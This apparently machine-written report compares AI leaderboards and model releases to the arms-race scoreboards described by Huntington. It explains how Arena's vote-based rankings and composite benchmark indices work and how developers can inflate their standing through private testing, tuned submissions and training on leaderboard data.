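# Public leaderboards and model releases as scoreboards in AI competition

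## Huntington on races in numbers and races in quality

AI models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or decisions. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable models, known as the frontier. Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models based on benchmark scores or on the votes of users who compare two answers. A release is when a developer makes a new model public. Some developers let people use the model through an app or a paid connection without giving out the model itself. Others release an open-weight model, which means they publish its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it.

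Releases and leaderboards give AI competition a public score, so journalists, investors and officials can look up which company or country is ahead, much as people before the First World War could compare the battleships of Britain and Germany. But battleships accumulate, while a new AI model mostly replaces the old one. That leaves open whether a contest over technology can produce as visible a ranking as a battleship count. The answer might matter, because the American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Arms Races* (1958) that contests in numbers of weapons are more likely to end in war than contests in their quality.

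### Arms races and ratio-goals

Huntington wanted to know when each of two familiar, opposing maxims is true. One tells states to prepare for war if they want peace, and the other holds that arms races inevitably lead to war. To answer this, he defined an arms race narrowly, as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. This definition excludes much military growth. A government may buy weapons to help its industry, or because it believes it needs a certain force whatever others do. In his view, the United States Navy grew in the 1880s and 1890s without reference to any rival. He also rejected the idea of a "general" race among many powers, which he considered several two-sided quarrels added together. That left him with thirteen cases, from the naval rivalry between Britain and France that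 began in 1840 to the nuclear one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

AI companies fit this definition poorly because they are not states and several compete at once. The United States and China fit it better, though they compete over a general technology with military uses rather than a stock of arms. The essay applies to AI only by analogy, and only to the extent that the same mechanisms operate there.

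The most important mechanism is how a state sets its targets. It can set an absolute goal, which is a fixed force it decides it needs, or what Huntington calls a ratio-goal, which depends on what a rival has. Britain set the number of its capital ships, the largest warships, by comparison with other navies, and the number of its cruisers by the demands of its empire. If every state had absolute goals, there would be no races, because none would build in response to another. A race begins when two states want ratios that cannot both hold.

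Ratios can also keep the peace for a long time. From the middle of the eighteenth century to the 1840s, the French navy stayed at roughly two-thirds the size of the British one, and both governments accepted this. After 1912 Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral behind the German battle fleet, went along with a ratio of 16 British capital ships to 10 German ones. States that try to change a ratio nearly always demand parity or superiority, since anything less is seldom worth the cost. A state that already leads 2 to 1 gains little by extending its lead to 3 to 1.

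### Expansion and replacement

A state can pursue its ratio-goal by expanding its existing forces, which Huntington calls a quantitative race, or by replacing them with new and more effective ones, which he calls a qualitative race. His clearest quantitative case is the rivalry between the French and German armies from 1871 to 1914, where the decisive measures were the size of each side's peacetime army and the reserves it could call up. Germany added 25,000 men in its army bill of 1880, citing reforms abroad. France reorganized its army in 1889 and drafted a much larger share of its young men. Germany added 20,000 more in 1890 and a still larger number three years later.

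Huntington's longest example of a qualitative race is the naval rivalry of the 1850s and 1860s. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line, which were large warships armed with guns, and France had 45. France then concentrated on steam. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line, and Britain's remaining lead in sail, 35 to 10, no longer mattered much. Britain rebuilt its lead in steam, and France turned to ironclads, warships with armour plating. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or under construction and Britain had 7. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, 19 to 13, and the two navies settled back to about 3 to 2, their starting ratio.

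Huntington states his claim about war in two different ways. In the middle of the essay he writes that, if the two sides' grievances are about equal, war becomes more likely the more quantitative the race is, and less likely the longer the race lasts. In his summary he writes that a quantitative race is more likely to reach a "definite end in war, arms agreement, or victory for one side". The second claim is much weaker, because a race can reach a definite end without war. His reasons support both versions to some extent.

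### Why numbers should be more dangerous

Huntington first compares how the two kinds of race affect the balance of power. In a simple race in numbers, the side with more resources and determination pulls ahead, and the other is unlikely to catch up. Huntington compares it to a marathon of unknown length, which ends when one runner is exhausted or when the one about to fall behind draws a gun on the other. A race in quality is more like a series of hundred-yard dashes, each with a fresh start, because a new weapon makes the old ones less valuable and the side that owned the most old weapons loses the most.

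For example, when Britain introduced the *Dreadnought*, a new kind of battleship armed throughout with heavy guns, in the years after 1904, it made its own fleet obsolete along with everyone else's. One British naval expert estimated that Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany 28. In 1908 Britain had 63 older battleships to Germany's 26, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1, but its lead in authorized Dreadnoughts was only 12 to 9, or 1.3 to 1. Admiral John Fisher pushed the design through anyway, arguing that other navies were about to build such ships and that Britain had better be first. Huntington thinks Fisher was right, because even at their closest, in 1911, the Germans had only 64 percent of British strength in the new class.

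Huntington argues that one side is unlikely to keep an innovation to itself, because rivals tend to invent the same things at about the same time. Before the First World War, private arms firms sold to any government that would pay. Later, when states did their research in secret, separate laboratories working on the same problem still tended to reach the same answer. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States had one, and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after. A weapon also takes years to go from design to quantity production, so word of it leaks out and the second power can start its own program before the first has enough of them to use.

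The last step transfers badly to AI. Software can be copied at almost no cost, so a developer can deploy a finished model on a large scale without years of manufacture, and a follower has less time to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a paper on international relations, also rejects the premise that a lead in quality always disappears. It argues that AI that generally surpasses people might arrive quickly, through systems that speed up their own development, and that a state with a decisive advantage of this kind could replace international anarchy with hierarchy. If that is possible, one race in quality could be the last. Huntington, writing about warships and bombs, said that fear of a decisive breakthrough had "virtually no basis in recent experience".

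His argument about balance also has a gap. It depends on inequality being dangerous, yet he says elsewhere that some of the most stable relationships in history were unequal, and gives the century of French naval inferiority as his example. The danger he describes is a change in who is ahead. He thinks war becomes more likely just before superiority passes from one side to the other, because the side about to lose it may strike first. That side may also let the change happen and then try desperately to undo it, which gives the new leader a reason to fight while its gains last. A fast qualitative race could contain many such moments, if each side can see them coming, while a slow quantitative race with an obvious winner contains none.

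Huntington also compares the domestic effects of the two kinds of race. Races in numbers take a growing share of money, and sometimes of young men, away from civilian life. To sustain this, governments have to rouse the public and give it an enemy. Huntington thinks they cannot then calm this feeling, so eventually the burden of continuing the race seems worse than the risk of war. In a qualitative race, money moves from old weapons to new ones, and the question for ministers changes from "How much?" to "How soon?". British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. It fell again, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million, in the five years to 1908–09, the period in which the Dreadnought was introduced. A qualitative race occupies scientists and small specialist firms, and most people don't need to take part.

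Two of his own facts do not fit this well. The second series of budget figures stops just before 1909, when a false alarm about German shipbuilding led Britain to order four extra Dreadnoughts. His examples of public panic also include the invasion scares in England of 1847–48, 1851–53 and 1859–61. The last two fall in the years when France was building steam warships and ironclads, the period he uses to illustrate a qualitative race. So a qualitative race can frighten the public, at least when people suddenly learn that the other side has got ahead.

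Heavy costs can also end a race peacefully. Argentina and Chile armed against each other for twelve years over their border, strained their finances about equally, and agreed in 1902 to limit their navies and send the remaining disputes to arbitration. This case is stronger evidence for the summary's claim that quantitative races come to definite ends than for the claim that they end badly.

### What the essay says about visibility

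The idea that visible relative standing marks a quantitative race is an interpretation assembled from several passages in Huntington, and two of them count against it. He never says that races in numbers are dangerous because everyone can see the numbers, as a theory of scoreboards would.

Governments can adjust their forces to a rival's only if they know roughly what the rival has, and Huntington calls the "general availability of information concerning armaments" a precondition for an arms race. Before the nineteenth century, when news travelled slowly, a state often had only a vague idea of its neighbours' preparations. But the need for information applies to every arms race, including qualitative ones.

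Huntington also distinguishes between similar and complementary forces to explain when counting is enough. Two battle fleets are similar forces because they fight each other with the same kind of weapon, so "a purely quantitative measurement usually suffices" to compare them. Bombers and the fighters that defend against them are complementary, so comparing them requires judging how well one kind of weapon works against another. This distinction is separate from the one between quantitative and qualitative races. French and British ironclads were similar forces in a qualitative race, and Huntington counts them year by year. Qualitative races have scoreboards too, but the thing being counted keeps changing.

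Huntington's remark that every arms race is quantitative at bottom is the strongest support for the scoreboard reading. Two states start with conflicting ideas of the proper balance between them, and each expresses its idea as a ratio of the decisive weapon. Governments state their aims in numbers even when engineers decide the outcome, and the ratios they want stay roughly the same when a new weapon becomes decisive.

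In Huntington's account, a race needs information that both sides act on, but that information need not be accurate. He reports that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. The two governments agreed about the armies of third countries. He writes that armed services tend to overstate the enemy's strength, and that governments that want to save money tend to dismiss the warnings. In 1956, exaggerated reports of Soviet aircraft production helped persuade Congress to give the Air Force an extra $900 million.

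### Does the claim hold up?

Huntington admits that the two types rarely occur alone. He does not sort his thirteen cases by type or count how many of each type ended in war. A table in the 1987 reprint by the Federation of American Scientists, an association concerned with arms policy, does both. The editor added the table, partly on another scholar's advice, and noted that its judgments were not explicit in the original.

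The table gives weak support to Huntington's claim that races in numbers are more likely to end in war than races in quality. Of the twelve races that had finished, it labels six as quantitative only, and four of those ended in war, compared with one of the six that had some qualitative element. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about one time in four. The cases are also not independent, because four of the five races that ended in war were between countries that fought each other in the Second World War, so the five led to only two wars. The effect of type is also hard to separate from that of length. The four quantitative races that ended in war lasted three to seven years, while the two that petered out lasted twenty. That fits Huntington's other claim, that danger fades with time, though a war also cuts a race short.

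A race in numbers may be a result of approaching war as well as a cause. An editorial note in the 1987 reprint of Huntington's essay suggests that governments that seriously expect to fight soon will buy large numbers of whatever weapons exist, while governments competing for prestige or long-term advantage can wait for better ones. Huntington partly concedes this when he writes that a power that stopped innovating and multiplied its existing weapons would be giving a fairly clear sign that it meant to fight.

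*The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (Jennings, 1974) is the most direct test, though it covers a single rivalry. Jennings, an army colonel at the National War College in Washington, defined a quantitative race as one in which arms grew by at least 5 percent a year for three years or more, with a matching rise on the other side. In a qualitative race, new weapons had to make the old ones obsolete about every five years. Between 1945 and 1973, he found an intense quantitative race from 1949 to 1953, a possible and milder one from 1961 to 1968, and a growing emphasis on quality, with six revolutionary changes in long-range nuclear forces in 28 years. In opinion polls, American fear of war peaked around the Korean War and mostly declined afterwards. By the early 1970s, the two powers had reached rough nuclear parity and were signing agreements.

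That is the pattern Huntington predicted, and Jennings gives the thesis "qualified" support. The qualification is large. Each side could by then destroy the other, and the Soviet Union had a hostile China on its border. Either fact could explain the caution. Jennings also had to rely on Western estimates for much of the Soviet data. He notes that the French thinker Raymond Aron took the opposite view and saw innovation as the main threat to coexistence. A single rivalry that did not end in war is not enough to show whether Huntington or Aron was right.

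Studies with larger samples have tested a broader question, whether arms races of any type precede war. *simple tests for arms races war* (2025), a teaching post by a political scientist, reviews the statistical dispute and adds a new analysis. Michael Wallace reported an enormous effect in 1979. Paul Diehl could not reproduce it. He objected that the method could count one-sided build-ups as races, and that most of the evidence came from the world wars, which were split into many pairs of countries. In 1997, Susan Sample found a smaller but distinct effect, and the post's new analysis supports her finding.

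| Study | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *simple tests for arms races war*, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

By the better estimates, a confrontation that follows a mutual build-up is two to three times as likely to become a war, though about three in four still do not. None of these comparisons separates quantity from quality, so they don't test Huntington's distinction. They also can't rule out that bad relations cause both the build-up and the war. Gray (1982) makes this point most forcefully in *Understanding the Arms Race*. He argues that states that think they may fight each other naturally arm, so we should expect some overlap between arms races and wars,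 and that "arms race" may be mainly a metaphor that draws attention away from the underlying politics. He still describes an American–Soviet race, in which the United States competed less intensely than the Soviet Union.

Huntington's claim about war is plausible but poorly tested. The mechanisms are better supported. States do set goals by comparing themselves with particular rivals, innovation does make old leads less valuable, and sudden news of falling behind has caused alarm. A study of AI rankings can use these mechanisms without assuming that races in numbers cause wars.

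### Four conditions for a scoreboard

This report infers from Huntington's cases four conditions that a public AI ranking would have to meet to serve the same purpose as a ship count. The two sides need a common unit, both must be able to see the score, the score must bear on what decides the contest, and a lead must last long enough to act on. Huntington doesn't list these conditions himself, and someone else might draw them differently.

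The unit has to be one in which a government could state a ratio-goal, such as three battleships to two. A model that answers 60 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly is not one and a half times as able as one that answers 40 percent, because the gap depends on which questions the designers chose. A ranking gives only the order of the models. Comparisons of weapons also depended on the choice of unit. According to Jennings, the Soviet Union passed the United States in 1970 in the number of bombers and missiles that could reach the other's territory, while the United States stayed ahead in the number of warheads its bombers and missiles could deliver. Each country therefore led in one reasonable unit. Jennings could not fully settle whether missiles with several warheads were an advance in quality or just more weapons.

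Both sides must also see roughly the same score. The French and German armies of 1914 did not meet this condition, since each government thought it was the one behind. In AI, releasing a model does much to make the score visible to both sides, because outsiders can then test the model for themselves. Models that a company keeps for its own use don't appear in public rankings, so a ranking can be accurate about released models and wrong about who leads. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that AI could produce pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power and a fear of being overtaken. A trusted ranking might reduce the uncertainty, but it could increase the fear by showing that a rival is catching up.

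A score matters only if it tracks what decides the contest or if the rivals take it as a sign of strength. Huntington observes that rivals concentrate on one decisive weapon, usually the one with which they can hurt each other most. A lead in anything else counts for little, as Britain found with its sailing ships in 1858. Nobody has settled what is decisive in AI. It could be military use, revenue, or the speed at which AI improves further AI, and a score on mathematics problems may be a poor guide to any of them. Jeremy Stone, who edited the 1987 reprint, remarks in his commentary that the American–Soviet race was a symbol of political strength only so far as the two parties took it for one. Similarly, if two governments treat first place on a leaderboard as proof of strength, the ranking affects their rivalry whether or not it measures anything that would decide a war or a market.

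Durability looks like the hardest of the four for AI to meet. Battleship counts changed over years, which gave parliaments time to notice, debate and vote money. If first place on a leaderboard changes every few weeks, a government that sets out to overtake the leader may face a different leader before the money arrives. But relative standing can last even when the things being ranked are replaced. Britain and France began their naval race with wooden sailing ships at a ratio of about 3 to 2, and the ratio was about the same at the end, after they had moved to steam and then iron.

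## How leaderboards rank AI models and how developers influence the ranking

Arena, a public site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, is the best-known AI ranking based on users' votes. On 22 November, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Arena scores are closer to a common unit than benchmark percentages are, because a lead in score converts into an expected share of wins.

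### From a vote to a score

When a visitor to Arena types a request, the site chooses two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes, a voter can prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes. Visitors can also compare two models that they pick by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count toward the ranking. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the result, at least when voters can't recognize a model by its style.

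Arena discards some votes before it calculates rankings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site tightened its filters in July 2025. It keeps only a limited sample of the requests that visitors repeat most often, which removes around 10 percent of votes. It also drops conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its name, which make up less than 4 percent.

The remaining votes go into the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. ("Model" here means a set of equations, not an AI model.) It treats each competitor as having one fixed strength, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. On Arena's scale the formula is:

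P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the first AI model's score minus the second's, and P is the probability that a voter prefers the first. P is one half when the scores are equal and 10/11, or about 91 percent, when the first model leads by 400 points.

A computer calculates the scores from the votes by finding the set of scores that would have made those votes most likely. In the basic version of the method, these scores make each AI model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, with a tie counting as half a win. If two models were compared only with each other, in 1,000 votes, and the first won 560, solving the formula for d gives 400 × log₁₀(560/440), a lead of about 42 points. With hundreds of models, the calculation also uses results against shared opponents. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it can estimate how A would do against C even if no voter has compared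 them.

Only the difference between two Arena scores is meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so Arena has to set the level arbitrarily. In 2025 it did this by fixing the score of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. The ratio of two scores is therefore as meaningless as the ratio of two benchmark percentages, but the difference corresponds to a ratio of wins to losses. A lead of 70 points means about three wins for every two losses, so a government could in principle state one of Huntington's ratio-goals on this scale, although the ratio would measure voters' preferences rather than a quantity of arms, such as battleships.

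Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits people, whose skill changes over time. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an announcement by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explains that the group switched to Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of the votes, because most released AI models do not change and the site has a complete record of the votes. The first reason is weaker for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can alter them without notice. LMSYS had counted two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 as one model. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. LMSYS could not yet tell whether the June version was worse or whether Arena's users had changed.

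### From a score to a rank

Each score comes with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the votes. By the formula above, 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents give an interval of about 22 points on either side of the score, and halving it takes four times as many votes. Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard, though most models collect more.

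These margins are large compared with the gaps between the top models. The table shows the top ten on 22 November 2026, with the share of votes the leader is expected to win against each of the others.

| Place | Model | Arena score | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1,512 | 52.2% |
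| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,507 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1,504 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1,503 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1,501 | 53.7% |

The leader's 7-point lead means that it should win about 51 percent of votes against the runner-up. Places seven to ten span only 2 points, so the model in seventh place should win about 50.3 percent of votes against the one in tenth. A reader who sees only the ranks can't tell how close these models are. In Arena's software category, first place was ahead by a single point on the same day. Even differences that look large on the board are modest in use. Gemini 4 Argon led MiMo-V2.6-Pro by 39 points, which means that it should win about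 56 percent of votes between the two. Arena recommended MiMo-V2.6-Pro as nearly as good for a tenth of the price.

Small leads also take many votes to confirm. If voters compared two models only with each other, it would take about 9,500 votes to be 95 percent confident that a 7-point lead was real, and about 116,000 for a 2-point lead.

Next to each model's place, Arena reports a "rank spread", the best and worst places consistent with all the models' confidence intervals. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is the number of models, including itself, whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. If every interval extended 5 points each way, Gemini 4 Carbon could be first or second, while Claude Opus 4.7, listed as tenth, could be anywhere from fifth to at least fifteenth. Newspapers and company announcements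 can still quote a single place, since Arena lists the models in that order and gives no two the same place.

A confidence interval covers only chance variation in the votes, not whether Arena's visitors resemble other users or can judge hard questions. Arena says its text ranking shows which model is best at "everyday chat", so the order can look odd to someone who reads it as a list of the most capable models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena added in February 2026, was one point ahead of the later and more expensive Claude Fable 5.2. No OpenAI model was in the top fifteen, although GPT-6 Astra had been on the board since September. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's founding paper, found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This is good evidence that the votes measure the quality of answers, but models were weaker then and their mistakes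 were probably easier to notice.

### Rankings that combine many tests

Composite indices rank models by their combined benchmark scores rather than by visitors' preferences. For example, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average of scores on benchmarks in fields such as science and programming. Whoever creates an index chooses the benchmarks and their weights, and that choice can decide the order when models are close.

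A leaderboard can weight its tests in more than one valid way, and the choice can change which model leads. Suppose Model A scores 80 percent on a programming test and 60 percent on a science test, and Model B scores 70 and 68. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 69. If science counts for 60 percent of the total, B leads by 68.8 to 68.

New versions of an index can have a larger effect, because they usually replace saturated tests, on which the best models get almost everything right. The remaining differences on such a test are tiny and may come from errors in the answer key. If it has 500 questions, one percentage point is five questions. Suppose the imaginary index also includes an old mathematics test on which A scores 98 and B scores 97. With the three tests weighted equally, A leads by about 79 to 78. The publisher then replaces the mathematics test with a harder one, on which A scores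 30 and B scores 45. Now B leads by about 61 to 57, and both totals have fallen by around 20 points, although neither model has changed. Retiring a saturated test resets an index roughly as the *Dreadnought* reset the count of battleships, except that the publisher of the index decides when this happens.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) describes a more basic weakness of simple averages: they treat all questions as interchangeable, although some are harder and some reveal much more about ability. A few questions may even be harmful, because better models are more likely to get them wrong. Psychologists who design tests for people address this with item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two, so a question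 has the same role as an opponent on Arena.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a version of this method that treats whole benchmarks like single questions. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, also uses item response theory. Such an index can compare models that have taken different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. A saturated benchmark automatically loses its influence on the top places, because a nearly perfect score gives little information about how far a model's ability exceeds the test. But the newest models' scores then depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard for them, and on the assumption that one number can summarize ability. Federiakin adds that very long benchmarks give precise scores but often lack a clear definition of what they measure. A precise score for "reasoning" is of limited use if two benchmarks measure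 different things under that name.

Fixed tests can also be contaminated. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model can reproduce the answers. A developer may cause this on purpose, or by accident because training data includes much of the public internet. Arena was supposed to be much harder to prepare for, because its visitors ask new questions every day.

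### Testing many versions in private

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a few large companies had found ways to prepare for Arena with the operators' help. The researchers combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025, which let them identify unreleased models appearing under code names.

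Developers could test several versions of a model on Arena in this way, look at the scores, and publish only the one they preferred. In the months Singh and colleagues observed, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard, all shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 versions and Reka, a small company, tested one. The researchers found none from universities.

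Both sides of this dispute had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. Arena's operators sell evaluation services to AI developers.

Private testing could inflate a developer's score even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions, each with a true score of 1,500, and chance in the votes gives the measured scores a standard deviation of 10 points, close to the 11 points that 1,000 votes would leave. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations above the true score, or around 1,520. If the developer publishes only that version, its score will be about 20 points too high. On the November 2026 leaderboard,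 20 points separated first place from fifth.

The first few versions add the most points each. Three versions would add about 8 points, ten about 15, and fifty about 22. The limit of three versions at a time that Singh and colleagues proposed would therefore remove more than half of the advantage in this example.

Estimates of the real effect differ widely. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported gains of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 from twenty. These figures can't describe the same situation, because more versions should give a larger gain. They correspond to versions whose scores typically vary by about 65 and 27 points respectively. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen this variation arbitrarily, and put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The arithmetic above gives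 about 14 points for 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the versions' scores differ only by luck.

If the versions really differ, part of the gain is real, because the developer has found a version that Arena's visitors prefer. The operators consider this a useful service. They also point out that new votes reduce the effect of luck. If a model enters with 1,000 private votes and then collects 9,000 public ones, an initial error of 20 points shrinks to about 2. This is correct, but the error is largest when the model first appears on the board, which is also when its rank gets the most attention.

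Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. The operators replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. They are right, but a developer who could publish the higher score would still have ranked above those four models. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The company had considered both for release and its own tests had found them about equally good, so the ranking would have depended on which one it chose.

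### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case involved Maverick, one of the open-weight Llama 4 models that Meta released in early April 2025. It took second place on Arena, which confused users because they did not find it better than some models ranked below it, according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The likely explanation was that Meta had given Arena a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one the public could download.

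The released version of Maverick has done far worse. On Arena's board of November 2026, it ranked 260th out of 427. That rank exaggerates the drop, because most of the models above it are newer. But more than thirty of them were already public before April 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024 and Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B. Among the models of its time, the released Maverick would have ranked in the thirties. This estimate is approximate, because Arena has since changed its methods and collected many more votes.

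A fall from second place to the thirties is too large for luck alone to explain. Tuning Maverick for conversation produced a model that Arena's visitors liked much more, and the ranking measured this correctly. The mistake was to treat the result as the rank of the product Meta released. This is a more serious problem than a few points of noise for anyone comparing countries or companies, because more votes would not have fixed it.

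### Training on Arena's questions

Developers can also learn from the requests that Arena's visitors type. A company that runs its own model receives every request Arena sends it, so it collects more data when its models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. On its busiest day, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34 percent of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3 percent for a model from Reka.

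The operators replied that open models made up 40.9 percent of the comparisons, and that the study had reported 8.8 percent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the parameters. With open-weight models included, the study's own total is 38.6 percent, close to the operators' number. The operators also said that they show the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That explains the imbalance, but a company that leads today still gets more data for building its next model.

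This data is valuable because visitors repeat questions. Cohere received about 197,000 single-question conversations through Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, and about a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much training on Arena data could help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena (0, 30 or 70 percent). They gave each copy 500 difficult requests from ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena questions, and had another AI model judge its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

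| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training a model on Arena data more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, but did not improve its general knowledge. LMArena objected that ArenaHard differs from Arena because it has a fixed list of questions and no human voters. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models in the same order as human voters and still overrate a model trained for it. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can produce a narrow improvement, but not how many points a company would gain from human voters or whether any company trained its models this way.

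### What Arena changed

The researchers described private testing as an unstated policy. The operators answered that in March 2024 they had published rules for testing unreleased models, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. They had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But they promised to say explicitly in future that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules left this unclear.

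Arena has since acted on some of the criticism. In July 2025 it began to give more weight to comparisons involving models that had appeared less often. In September 2025 it began labeling anonymously tested models "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the public release. The Arena rules of April 2026 address the Maverick problem by requiring a developer whose model gets a score before release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one the public will get. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version.

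Under the rules, developers can still test several versions in private, with no fixed limit on the number, and can withdraw a version during testing and keep the results to themselves. The researchers had called for every score to be published, but Arena has not accepted that. The selection effect therefore remains possible. The label is meant to alert readers to it, and new votes are meant to correct it. How well this works depends on whether people who quote a rank in the first days also mention that it is preliminary.

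### How few votes can change first place

First place can depend on very few votes, even when developers don't try to influence the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied 57,477 Arena votes from the period when versions of GPT-4 held the top places. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to confirm the result. Removing two votes put a different version of GPT-4 first.

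The votes of two visitors with unusual preferences decided which model ranked first. In those votes, the version in second place lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The ranking method had predicted an almost certain win each time, and a vote changes a score more when the outcome is further from the prediction.

Removing a few results can also change sports rankings. Huang and colleagues could change the top basketball team by removing 17 of 109,892 professional games. Of the AI rankings they tested, MT-Bench was the most stable, and they had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the top model. In MT-Bench, experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, and the researchers attribute its stability to the experts and the careful questions. But MT-Bench compared only six models, so its ranking may have been more stable because the gaps between them were larger.

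*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended this work to adding and reversing votes. On the same set of Arena votes, reversing three votes or removing five changed which model ranked first. Both teams used shortcuts to find the votes, so even fewer might be enough. Both also used old data, and the 2026 leaderboard has far more votes. That should make its ranking harder to change, though the score gaps between the top models are still small.

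These results describe the worst case, in which someone picks exactly the right votes to change. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the order of the models barely moved. They also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across seven datasets. Readers who check the intervals are therefore much better protected than those who look only at ranks, though on the Arena data, reversing 12 votes was still enough to swap two models in the middle of the ranking.

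Removing a whole model can change the ranking more widely. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential of the 64 models in the Arena data, along with the 6 percent of votes that involved it, 28 models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Arena retires models regularly. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score is based on the questions visitors asked while it was active. If visitors later ask different kinds of questions, the old score can distort the scores of models that were once compared with it. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it retires.

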